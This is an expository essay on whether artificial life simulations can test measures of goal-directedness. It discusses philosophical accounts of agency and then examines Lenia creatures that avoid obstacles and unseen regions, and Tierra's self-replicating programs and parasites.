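# Artificial life simulations as testbeds for measuring emergent goal-directedness

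## Goals, agents and worlds without a designed objective

Artificial life is the study of how features of living things, such as self-maintenance and agency, can arise in computer simulations and other artificial media. In Lenia, one such simulation, small patterns of active cells hold their shape while they glide across a grid. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) blanked out parts of the grid and found that several of the patterns tend to turn away from the blanks, which could destroy them. Nobody had designed or evolved the patterns to do this. What would justify saying that such a pattern has a goal?

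The field studies very different kinds of entity, which is part of the difficulty. Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. Its "creatures" are localised patterns that keep their form while their cells change. Tierra and Avida are worlds of digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time or space. Animats are simulated animals with sensors, motors and a small evolved controller. A programmer gives an animat its body and senses at the start, whereas a Lenia world starts with neither. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) treat the appearance of a body as something to explain before discussing behaviour.

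### Agency

In the most general philosophical sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The standard account ties action to intention, which would rule out everything studied in artificial life. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, beings that cannot act intentionally also seem to show genuine agency, and the field uses this wider sense.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complained that most definitions in robotics and artificial intelligence were incomplete. To call an agent a system that tries to fulfil its goals leaves open what trying is and what a goal is. They proposed three conditions instead:

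- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system itself adjusts how it and its environment interact.
- **Normativity:** those adjustments can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system.

Gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten is an individual, and warmth is good for it, but when its mother warms it, the mother does the adjusting. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient but aren't governed by any norm of the patient's. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism running meets all three conditions, because it is an individual, does the adjusting itself, and does so according to a norm of its own.

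Barandiaran and his co-authors built a fuller definition from these cases. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated. The network also changes its coupling with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

A Lenia creature partly fits this. Its cells sustain one another, and it can fail, since a bad enough disturbance dissolves it. It is much less clear whether it adjusts its coupling with the environment. The turn away from a blank region is just what the update rule produces when something disturbs one flank, so the turn looks like something that happens to the creature. But creatures of different shapes respond differently to the same kind of region, so the creature's own organisation does affect the response.

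Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would reject the project of measuring goal-directedness in simulations. He argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets both its target and its environment from somebody else. The point about targets applies most strongly to systems trained on an explicit objective. Lenia's rule contains no target, but a person wrote the rule, and a computer maintains the grid whatever the creature does. Barandiaran and colleagues take life as their clearest example of agency but do not require metabolism, which leaves more room for simulated agents.

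### Marks of goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is a less demanding notion, and researchers can study it without settling that dispute. It is the degree to which a system's behaviour tends towards the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances.

The classical marks of goal-directedness are persistence (the system gets back on course after a disturbance), plasticity (it can reach the outcome by several routes) and equifinality (it reaches the same outcome from several starts). Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, use the example of a homing torpedo. The noise of passing whales draws it off course, but it heads for the target ship again once they have gone. It also finds the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. Not everyone uses the labels in the same way. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account much later work builds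 on, used "plasticity" for both alternative routes and different starts. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, adds concerted action and negative feedback to the marks.

Lee and McShea turn persistence into a number:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves a thing makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. A thing that always moves closer scores 1 and a random walker scores about 0. *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient had a measured persistence of about 0.04 over most of the channel, with a move counted every half second. With R at 0.5, that means roughly 52 moves in 100 brought them closer to the goal. At this time scale, a textbook case of goal-directed behaviour scores barely above chance, even though the population still drifts towards the attractant.

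Their measure of plasticity compares the length of the path with the starting distance. Plasticity is 1 if each extra unit of starting distance adds one unit to the path, and 0.2 if it adds five. They treat both measures as matters of degree and set no threshold for calling a system goal-directed.

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any push, so it passes the classical tests for goal-directedness, though few people would say it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines Nagel's attempts to exclude such cases. If the behaviour must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature still qualifies. If two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Bedau concludes that the problem is trying to define goals in purely descriptive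 terms, without reference to what is good for anything. If he is right, no purely descriptive definition can distinguish the marble from an animal that has goals, such as a woodpecker.

Heylighen avoids this problem by defining a goal as an attractor, a state the system settles into, that lies far from equilibrium. This includes living things but excludes marbles at rest. Cool and colleagues point out that it also excludes Lenia, which has no obvious energy variable, and they prefer to put the marble, the creature and the human being on one scale. A single scale is probably more useful for comparing simulated worlds, but it means that a score above zero proves very little by itself. Anyone who proposes a measure should therefore also test it on something like the marble.

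The marble returns to the same state each time, while a Lenia creature recovers its shape but may move off in a new direction. Cool and colleagues call the creature's recovery partial equifinality.

### Function, behaviour and internal goal

People who say that an organism "has a goal" may mean that selection favoured one of its traits for some effect, that the organism's behaviour tends towards some outcome, or that something inside the organism represents that outcome and helps to bring it about. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives cases where some of these are true of an organism and others are not.

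Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the day. This behaviour tends to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with artificial lamps can show. Selection likely favoured it for a benefit that correlates with light, such as escape from predators. The behaviour's goal therefore differs from its function, and neither requires the plankton to represent anything.

Watching an animal reach an outcome is not enough to show that it has an internal goal. In one test from animal psychology, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive to it. A rat that keeps pressing as before is acting from habit, while one that stops was pressing because of the reward's current value to it. Observers can also easily mistake a simple rule for planning. The *Portia* spider seems to survey the ground before taking long detours to its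 prey, even losing sight of it on the way, but experiments found that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view and does not plan.

By these distinctions, the Lenia creature has only outcome-tending behaviour. It has no ancestors that were selected for avoiding blank regions, and Cool and colleagues trace the avoidance to the same dynamics that maintain the creature's shape, with no explicit representation of danger. A digital organism does have an evolutionary history, so its traits can have functions, but that history cannot establish whether it also has internal goals.

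Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can determine a system's goal, because too many possible goals fit the same movements. A salmon may also swim towards a stream that has dried up, so the outcome it seeks need not exist. He thinks goal-directedness is a real feature of the world only if the systems that show it share something internal, and his best candidate is a representation of the goal.

### Degrees of designed objective

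A designed objective is a target, score or reward that the experimenter built into the world or into the search for creatures. Few worlds are completely free of designed objectives.

| How the entities come about | What people contribute | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| People look for lifelike patterns | The rule, and a judgement about what looks alive | Lenia, explored by hand |
| A program searches with a target | The rule's general form, and a score for each candidate | Lenia, in the search by Hamon and colleagues |
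| Selection by replication alone | An instruction set, a first self-copying program, mutation and scarce resources | Tierra; some animat worlds |
| Replication plus bonuses for tasks | The same, and a list of tasks that earn extra processor time | Avida, in its usual form |
| An explicit fitness score | A number that decides which individuals breed | Many animat experiments |

The rows are not a strict ranking. The search that Hamon and colleagues ran picks a position on the grid, then adjusts the rule and the starting pattern until a creature ends up near that position despite obstacles. It therefore partly selects for the ability to get past obstacles. Some of the creatures also survive a change of scale or a collision with another creature, neither of which was part of the search, so those results are better evidence of what can emerge without being selected for. Similarly, in Avida, it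 is not very surprising that programs evolve to perform a task that earns a bonus, but how they perform it may be surprising.

Even the top row involves selection, because observers keep the interesting patterns and discard the rest. Hamon and colleagues note that random Lenia rules rarely produce localised patterns, and produce moving ones even more rarely. People have already selected the creatures in a catalogue for lasting and looking alive. Cool and colleagues chose four stable, moving creatures from such a catalogue, so the fact that these creatures hold together is weak evidence of anything. The avoidance is stronger evidence, because nobody had chosen the creatures for it and one of the four lacks it.

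### Entropy and mutual information

Several measures of agency come in bits, the units of information theory. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has learned Y.

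Suppose a lamp shows green when a fair coin lands heads and red when it lands tails. If the lamp never errs, it carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If it errs one time in ten, whichever way the coin fell, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the lamp carries 0.53. A lamp that changes colour at random carries no information about the coin. The same calculation gives the information that an animat's controller holds about the position of some food, with the food's position in place of the coin and the controller's state in place of the lamp.

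Mutual information is symmetrical and does not reveal causes. Two lamps controlled by the same coin flip share a full bit of mutual information, though neither affects the other. Barandiaran and colleagues raise a related worry about statistical measures of influence. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look physically much the same except for a split second at the edge, so distinguishing them statistically would require a large sample of nearly identical jumps.

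### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached goals through prediction. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or by assuming it will work as designed, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out is how people normally deal with their computers. The observer can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that having beliefs is an objective matter, but that it can only be confirmed by seeing whether this strategy succeeds. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) drew on the Game of Life, a simpler cellular automaton than Lenia. In his view, its moving shapes are real because tracking them gives a much shorter description of the grid than listing every cell.

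It is easy to take the intentional stance, even towards a thermostat. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, therefore requires a goal to unify behaviour that a mechanical account would explain separately. An animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different cues, meets this condition, but a thermostat does not, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. MacDermott et al., in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, formalise the stance by scoring a system on how well the assumption that it pursues a given goal predicts its choices.

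### Known rules and complete records

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective, because it measures how well a formal model fits a system and somebody has to choose the model. A mouse in a maze might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and much of its behaviour fits all three. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulation.

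Simulated worlds have practical advantages for this. The experimenter knows the complete rule, can record every state, and knows whether anybody wrote in a target. The experimenter can also restart a run repeatedly from exactly the same point with a single cell or instruction changed, which provides the near-identical jumps that the cliff example requires. A large language model's weights are equally open to inspection, but there are billions of them, and Rajcic and Søgaard describe them as unfathomable to the engineer.

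Artificial life simulations provide some cases that ought to be easy to judge, even though a complete account of a creature's mechanism does not settle whether it has a goal. A measure of goal-directedness is bad if it ranks a motionless pattern above an animat that finds its food from every starting point and around every obstacle, and this is easy to check in simulation.

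## Lenia: moving patterns that avoid damage

To judge whether anyone built avoidance into a Lenia creature, we need to know the rule that runs its world and how people found the creature. Chan (2019), in *Lenia*, defined a short rule that is a smoothed version of the Game of Life. Instead of being either on or off, each cell holds a number from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and the neighbourhood that affects it can be many cells wide.

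### The update rule

At each time step the program does three things for every cell:

1. It takes a weighted sum, U, of the values in the neighbourhood. The weights, which together make up the kernel, depend only on distance and add up to 1.
2. It converts U into a growth rate between −1 and 1. Growth peaks when U equals a preferred value μ, and σ sets how quickly it falls off on either side.
3. It adds a small fraction Δt of that growth to the cell's value, then clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

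In symbols:

G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

new value = clip(old value + Δt · G(U))

The best-known creature is Orbium, a small disc with a stalk across the middle. Its kernel is a ring that gives no weight to the cell itself and the most weight to cells halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood. Its settings are μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.016, so a cell grows only if U is between about 0.131 and 0.169. With Δt = 0.1, a cell at 0.50 rises to 0.60 if U is exactly 0.15 but drops to about 0.40 if U is 0.20, so crowded regions decay. In empty space, U is 0 and growth is −1, but clipping keeps the cells at 0.

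Orbium moves because cells ahead of it fall inside this band while cells at its rear fall outside. The front fills and the back empties, so the pattern shifts across the grid while the cells stay in place. Within a short time, Orbium occupies entirely different cells. The rule contains no term for Orbium, its outline or its direction of travel.

It is less clear why the shape holds together. Chan speculates that a feedback loop maintains it. In this account, each lump of mass adds a ring of influence around itself, the overlapping rings determine where growth can happen, and growth determines where the lumps are. Chan also says that the mechanisms of self-organisation and self-regulation in Lenia are not well understood. Nobody can even be certain that an undisturbed Orbium will last for ever, because the only way to find out is to keep running it.

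The creatures are also more delicate than videos of them suggest. When Chan made Orbium patterns collide, some bounced off each other or fused, but sometimes one or both vanished, or the combined mass exploded across the grid. For this reason, Guillet and Jülicher (2026), in *Continuous Game of Life*, describe Lenia's gliders, its moving patterns, as metastable. They also report, from earlier work, that gliders tend to lose their stability and vanish as the time step shrinks towards zero. Chan, however, had found that Orbium's mass, size and speed levelled off as the steps became finer. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, but the size of the time step, which the programmer chooses, seems to help keep some creatures alive.

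### Finding creatures

Chan's catalogue has more than 400 species in 18 families, and people found many of them by hand. A user changes the parameters or edits a pattern, watches the result and saves anything promising. Chan's criteria for saving a pattern are survival, long-term stability, aesthetic appeal and novelty. Finding Orbium took less manual work than most, since it sometimes forms by itself from random patches.

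Later work automated the search. In *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026) tested about 10,000 combinations of μ and σ for each of eight kernels. They started every system from 64 random patches at each of nine sizes and sorted the outcomes. Some runs enter a loop, typically because all activity has died out. In others the centre of mass settles down, typically because activity has filled the grid. The remaining runs correspond closely to moving creatures, which tend to occur at patch sizes between those that die out and those that fill the grid. This method found new families of creatures at parameter values where researchers had not expected any. However, it detects creatures by elimination, and Hudcová and colleagues still list what exactly counts as a creature as an open problem.

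Faldor and Cully (2024), in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, bred patterns with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each type. Most candidates explode or evaporate, so Faldor and Cully wrote fitness functions that favour compact, lifelike patterns, and they started the population from a creature that Chan had discovered. The search has a designed objective because a score decides which patterns stay, although they describe the method as not goal-directed and closer to natural evolution.

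Another limit of these searches is that each creature generally needs its own rule, so different species cannot meet and compete in one grid. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) removes this restriction by making the rule's parameters local, so they can differ between creatures.

### A search for creatures that get past obstacles

Hamon and colleagues wanted moving creatures that could survive a field of obstacles. They put the obstacles on a separate layer of the grid, with a fixed rule that destroys any mass on the same spot. The obstacles give off no signal, so a creature can detect one only through damage to its own shape, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch.

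The search program sets its own targets. It begins with 40 random parameter sets and records where the mass in each world ends up. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a target position, usually a little beyond the places that earlier patterns reached.
2. It takes from its records the parameter set that came closest to the target, and in four cycles out of five mutates it.
3. It runs the world for 50 steps with eight discs placed at random in the right half of the grid, and compares the final state with a small disc of mass at the target.
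4. It adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, meaning many small changes that each reduce the mismatch, with new obstacles each time.
5. It tests the result among 20 obstacle layouts and stores it with the average position reached.

Early targets lie close to the start on open ground, and later ones lie among the obstacles, so the patterns have to become faster and then tougher. The program adjusts 130 numbers in the update rule and the contents of a 40-by-40 starting patch.

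Reaching a position among obstacles was therefore a designed objective, and staying compact was one to a lesser extent, because the mismatch is smallest when the mass forms a tight disc. Nobody designed a body, a sensor or a controller. The target exists only in the search program's score, not in the finished world. A creature that reaches the target has not steered towards it, because nothing in its surroundings indicated where it was, and the only goal the creature might have is staying in one piece.

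Ten independent runs of the search produced 1,600 stored parameter sets. Of these, 486 passed a filter for stable moving creatures, which required a single body of bounded mass after 2,000 steps, forty times the length of a training run. Each creature then faced 50 layouts of 24 obstacles, with one obstacle placed directly in its path. Its robustness score is the share of layouts it survived, a practical substitute for measuring its whole cognitive domain (the set of disturbances it can survive). Of the 486 creatures, 261 scored at least 0.95, the threshold Hamon and colleagues set for calling a pattern a sensorimotor agent. Random search with the same number of simulation runs, about 117,000, found only 30 moving creatures.

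So the search is far better at producing moving creatures. It is less clearly better at producing robust ones, because 20 of the 30 creatures from random search also passed the robustness threshold, a larger share than among the 486. Those 20 had no training with obstacles, so stable moving patterns seem to survive an encounter with a stationary obstacle fairly often without it. The test also measures only survival, so a creature that got stuck behind a disc and kept its shape would pass.

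Many of the 261 creatures are probably close relatives rather than separate discoveries, because each new parameter set within a run starts from an earlier one. They also come disproportionately from a few runs. According to the appendix by Hamon and colleagues, two of the ten runs produced 183 of the 261, and one run produced none.

Hamon and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributed. Training without obstacles produced creatures that were faster on open ground but much less robust, even compared with obstacle-trained creatures of the same speed. Replacing gradient descent with random mutation mostly gave patterns that exploded or vanished. Picking targets uniformly across the grid gave only 110 moving creatures, because most of the distant targets were out of reach.

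### Disturbances outside the training

The more interesting results come from disturbances that the search never used. Hamon and colleagues ran 45 tests, using nine kinds of disturbance at five strengths each. They varied the number, size and speed of the obstacles, how often cells update, the noise in the updates and in the starting patch, and the scale of the whole pattern. The table gives average survival in some of these tests. For each source, it covers the ten creatures that moved fastest among obstacles, chosen from those with high robustness.

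| Test | Goal-setting search | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 stationary obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Very noisy starting patch | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Pattern shrunk to 0.15 of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Heavy noise in every cell update | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

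Creatures found by the search handle moving obstacles better than hand-found ones, but the groups hardly differ when the obstacles are stationary. No creature met a moving obstacle during training, so this is generalisation, though not very far from the training, since the search favoured fast creatures that recover quickly from collisions. Under heavy noise in the cell updates, the order reverses and the hand-found creatures do best, so robustness in Lenia does not look like one general ability. Hamon and colleagues say that their tests are specific to this system and that more general measures of agency are still to come.

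Hamon and colleagues trained every creature alone, so the search did not select for how creatures interact. Yet when several copies met in one grid, they often kept their separate bodies. Some pairs travelled together, parted at an obstacle and rejoined. Some collisions produced a third creature, apparently when one of the two had just hit a wall and was regrowing. Hamon and colleagues suspect that the copies stay separate because training penalised excess growth, and a neighbour's mass resembles excess growth. These observations come from watching videos, without counts, so they show only that these behaviours can occur.

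In a small experiment, Hamon and colleagues deleted part of a creature by hand in a grid with no obstacles. The creature regrew the missing part and ended up heading in a different direction. This indicates that creatures in this system change course through the same process that repairs their bodies.

### Regions that yield no information

Cool and colleagues studied the same connection in creatures that nobody had trained on obstacles. They chose Orbium and three others from Chan's catalogue, which go by the codes K4s, K6s and S1s, and exposed them to regions that destroy nothing. The program simply leaves these regions out when it computes the weighted sum:

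U = (sum over visible cells) / (share of the kernel's weight on visible cells)

The division keeps hidden cells from counting as empty by treating the hidden part of the neighbourhood as if it were as full as the visible part.

That assumption is enough to cause damage. Suppose a cell at Orbium's front edge has U at 0.15, the ideal value, and a tenth of its kernel's weight lies on empty ground ahead. Hiding that ground leaves the sum unchanged, but the program now divides it by the remaining weight, 0.9. U rises to about 0.167 and growth falls from 1 to about 0.16. If a fifth of the weight is hidden, growth falls to about −0.87, so a cell that was filling at the maximum rate now empties. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance they observed "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown. The arithmetic suggests that the creature, which has no way to register that information is missing, is simply reacting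 to a distortion of its own growth.

They put each creature in the middle of ten environments with hidden regions of different shapes, and ran it for 2,000 steps from each of 360 headings. The four behaved differently:

- Orbium travels straight until its neighbourhoods begin to overlap a hidden region, then turns away, more sharply as it gets closer. It does best when it approaches at an angle and worst head-on. On average it survived the longest.
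- K4s often follows the edge of a region and shoots off in a new direction at the end. Sometimes it collapses into a pulsating shape and re-emerges travelling the opposite way.
- K6s also tends to follow edges, and it can tolerate being partly hidden for a long time.
- S1s dies when it meets a hidden region.

Orbium begins to turn before any of its body is hidden because a cell's growth depends on everything within the kernel's radius, including ground Orbium has not reached. This makes the turn look like foresight.

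### Deciding that it is still the same creature

To claim that a creature "survived", we need a way to tell whether it is still the same creature, and Lenia does not provide one. The creature's cells change constantly, and its values vary slightly as it moves and turns on a square grid. Cool and colleagues compare two states of the grid by their values, ignoring position. They list the non-zero values in each state, sort them from highest to lowest, add zeros until the lists are equally long, and average the differences between matching entries. If one state had the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and another had 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the distance would be (0.1 + 0 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.1. The method is designed so that turning or shifting a creature barely changes its list.

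Next they recorded 5,400 snapshots of each species in undisturbed motion, across 90 headings, and took the median list as its standard form. The species' tolerance is the largest distance between any snapshot and this form. After a disturbance, a creature counts as recovered once its average distance from the standard form over five consecutive frames is below the tolerance. It counts as dead if its total mass falls below 0.01. Any other outcome, such as an explosion or a change into another form, counts as not recovered.

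One weakness of the measure is that scrambling Orbium's cells at random would leave the sorted list unchanged, giving a distance of zero. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that different patterns can share a list, but report that the method reliably separates the outcomes they care about. That is plausible, since a scrambled creature would soon dissolve or explode under the rule, which would change its list. The tolerance is a bigger concern when comparing species, because a creature whose shape naturally varies more gets a more lenient test.

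### Why the creatures turn

To find out where the turning comes from, Cool and colleagues hid a patch of three by three cells at each point on the creature's body, one point at a time. In all four species, disturbing the right flank tends to turn the creature left, and vice versa, but the size of the turn depends on where the patch is. In Orbium, a hidden patch is fatal within a thin strip that starts at the centre of the leading edge and widens into the core. A patch next to this fatal zone can turn the creature by up to about 180 degrees. In S1s, a patch is fatal across most of the front, so an approaching region usually kills the creature before it can turn. No patch of this size kills K6s, and its turns are comparatively weak.

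The creature turned sharply only when it recovered slowly and became badly distorted in the process, though many slow recoveries produced little turning. Cool and colleagues explain this using the creature's basin of attraction, the set of all states from which a system returns to the same stable pattern. After a mild disturbance, the creature is still deep inside its basin and soon recovers with nearly the same heading. A severe disturbance pushes it close to the edge, where small differences determine whether it dies or recovers and, if it recovers, which way it heads.

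The heading can change because the rule works the same way in every direction. An Orbium travelling north is as stable as one travelling east, so nothing restores the old course. The creature is like a marble in a circular trough. If the marble is knocked up the side, it rolls back to the bottom, perhaps at a different place along the trough, though a hard enough knock sends it out altogether. The bottom of the trough corresponds to the creature's shape, and the place along it to the heading.

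To avoid danger, a pattern must also change heading when disturbed, which S1s do only weakly, and the parts where a disturbance causes turning must meet the danger before the parts where a disturbance is fatal.

### Is this goal pursuit?

Cool and colleagues suggest that the creatures use their freedom to change heading in service of a more fundamental goal, preserving their form. Orbium returns to its form after many different disturbances, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion because people had picked the catalogued creatures for their stability.

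Nobody selected these patterns for turning away, but part of the behaviour needs no selection. Any pattern that moves and recovers its shape under a rule with no preferred direction can come out of a disturbance on a new heading. This doesn't explain why the new heading leads away from the danger. Lenia has no mechanics like those that send a marble left when it is knocked from the right, and Cool and colleagues say that turning away is a fixed property of each creature that "could have been otherwise". A creature that turned towards hidden regions would have the same freedom of heading and the same kind of basin, but its turns would lead to its death. Cool and colleagues do not yet know why some rules link disturbance to turning and others don't, and they cannot predict from a rule whether its creature will avoid anything.

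This weakens the idea that the creature turns in order to survive. Selection or learning could explain why an animal turns in the useful direction, but neither applies to Orbium, which would turn the same way even if turning were harmful. Its avoidance is better described as a lucky by-product of how it recovers, until someone finds a reason why stable creatures should tend to turn away.

There may be such a reason. All four species turn away from the disturbed side, including K6s, for which no patch was fatal, so the shared direction is not simply a result of those that turned the wrong way having died. But four is a small sample. If each species turned at random, all four would turn away one time in sixteen, and K4s and K6s are hardly independent because they come from the same family in Chan's classification. A survey of several hundred creatures would be much more convincing, and the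 automated searches have already found enough to run one. If nearly all turned away, stability itself would seem to produce avoidance, but if about half turned towards the disturbance, Orbium's avoidance would be a matter of chance.

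## Tierra and its successors: selection by replication alone

Unlike Orbium, the digital organisms in Tierra have ancestors, so selection could explain their behavior. Most evolutionary simulations score individuals and copy those that do well. Ray, an ecologist, built Tierra so that programs would copy themselves and success would consist only in leaving copies (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

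### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer. Its memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of memory and has its own simulated processor, and the processors run in short turns. Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to space. A program can write only to its own block and one it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run other programs' code.

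When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so the oldest usually go first, but a program moves up a place when one of its instructions causes an error. The system also flips bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 copied. Occasionally an instruction executes incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

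In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. To make his code more tolerant of such changes, Ray used only 32 instructions and had programs locate code by matching patterns. He borrowed this method from molecular biology, where molecules with complementary shapes bind to each other. Two of the instructions, written 0 and 1, do nothing except form patterns. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, even if it is in another program.

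### The ancestor and the parasite

Ray started each run with a single hand-written program, the ancestor. It has 80 instructions, numbered 0 to 79, and all it does is copy itself:

1. It searches backwards for 1111, which marks its start, and forwards for 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of that length.
3. It calls its copying code, which follows the pattern 1100 and copies one instruction at a time.
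4. It splits off the finished copy, which receives its own processor, and goes back to reserve another block.

The pattern 1100 occupies instructions 40 to 43. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42, the pattern becomes 1110, the same as the end marker. The forward search then stops there instead of at the true end marker at instructions 75 to 78. The program always counts one spacer instruction after the marker, so it calculates its length as 45 instructions, from 0 to 44.

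Its offspring therefore receives only those 45 instructions and lacks nearly all of the copying code, but it still has the instruction that calls 1100. If a full-length program lies within range, generally 200 to 400 instructions, the offspring's processor runs that program's copying code. The code copies whatever block the processor's registers (its small internal stores) specify, which here is the parasite itself. The false end marker is now in the right place for a 45-instruction program, so the parasite's own offspring are identical to it.

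Ray published the ancestor's full code in a companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. The code implies that the mutated parent already needed a neighbour's copying code, because the flipped bit had also removed the only marker for its own.

The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes for space and is quicker to copy. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. Parasites can also keep a community diverse. In one experiment, Ray turned mutation off and put hosts of 20 sizes together. After 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes were left, but when he added a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

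### Immunity, capture and cheating

Some programs of 79 instructions resist the parasite. The parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor, but it soon died out when Ray placed it between two of the resistant programs. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live alongside the resistant hosts, though 14 other programs of that length could not. Ray did not work out how this descendant got past their resistance.

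A parasite's processor normally runs the host's code to copy the parasite, then returns to the parasite's own code. In one "hyper-parasite", which differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, the copying code instead jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop. That loop measures the hyper-parasite again and puts its address and length into the registers, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

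Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a community of closely related programs. Programs that could replicate only in groups then took over. One of them, with 61 instructions, jumps to a pattern at the tail of a genome instead of the head. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the processor finds the pattern in that neighbour's tail and continues into the original program. Without such a neighbour, the program fails. The arrangement probably spread because it allows a shorter genome, with patterns of three instructions instead of four. Cheats of only 27 instructions appeared last, sitting between the cooperating programs and capturing processors that passed from one to the next.

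### Function without pursuit

There is a strong case that these mechanisms have functions, in the sense that selection favoured them for some effect. The first parasite was an accident, but its descendants spread because running a neighbour's code got them copied. The hyper-parasite's jump spread because it captured processors.

The case that any individual program pursues a goal is much weaker. The hyper-parasite measures itself again after every copy, whichever processor is running its code, without detecting parasites. Tierra's built-in search lets a parasite reach a host in either direction and at various distances, so this apparent plasticity comes from the system rather than the parasite. If no host is in range, the parasite's calls fail until the reaper deletes it.

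The closest thing to goal-directedness is the hyper-parasite's repeated measuring of itself, which resets the registers to its own address and length whatever they held before. This corrects one kind of disturbance, but a single fixed routine explains this behavior completely, as with the thermostat that Bennett's criterion excludes.

Although Tierra has no score, Ray's design choices affected what evolved. He wrote the ancestor, made errors shorten a program's life, and let programs run one another's code, without which there could have been no parasites. He also chose how processor time depends on length. If every program gets equal turns, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer turns to make a copy. The communities whose ecology Ray studied in detail all evolved under a bias towards small size. In runs without the bias, programs stayed about 80 instructions long for at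 least 178 million instructions of running time, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800 instructions.

One lineage evolved two tricks that nobody had selected for. In a run that allotted processor time in proportion to the space a program occupied, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that reserved 72 places and so received twice the time. Its copying loop also copied three instructions per pass instead of one, a technique known to human programmers.

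Ray concluded that the organisms "invent their own fitness functions". This reasonably describes the population, since the arrival of parasites changed which hosts did well, but it does not mean that any program had an aim of its own.

### Evolutionary activity

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed a way to measure this kind of adaptation. Their example is a grid world where simulated bugs look for food. A bug senses one of four food levels in each of five cells, so it can face 4⁵ = 1,024 situations. A table in its genome fixes a move for each one. Every table entry has a counter that goes up by one when the bug uses the entry. Offspring inherit the counts, but a mutation to an entry resets its counter to zero.

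Moving costs food, so an entry that prompts useless moves tends to disappear along with the bugs that carry it. A useful entry can build up a high count over many generations. If P(t, u) is the share of all entries in the population that have been used at least u times by time t, evolutionary activity is the rate at which that share falls as u passes a threshold u₀:

A(t) = −∂P(t, u)/∂u, taken at u = u₀

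Bedau and Packard set the threshold u₀ at 75 uses, high enough that most useless entries vanish before reaching it. If 6% of entries have at least 75 uses and 5% have at least 76, A is about 0.01, meaning that roughly one entry in a hundred is passing the threshold.

Bedau and Packard argue that activity measures teleology, or goal-directed behaviour. In their view, behaviour is functional if it is useful, but goal-directed only if it occurs because it is useful. A lucky mutation is functional at once and becomes goal-directed when its usefulness helps explain why later bugs still have it. They accept that the bugs are hardwired and cannot choose, and call this a limiting case of teleology.

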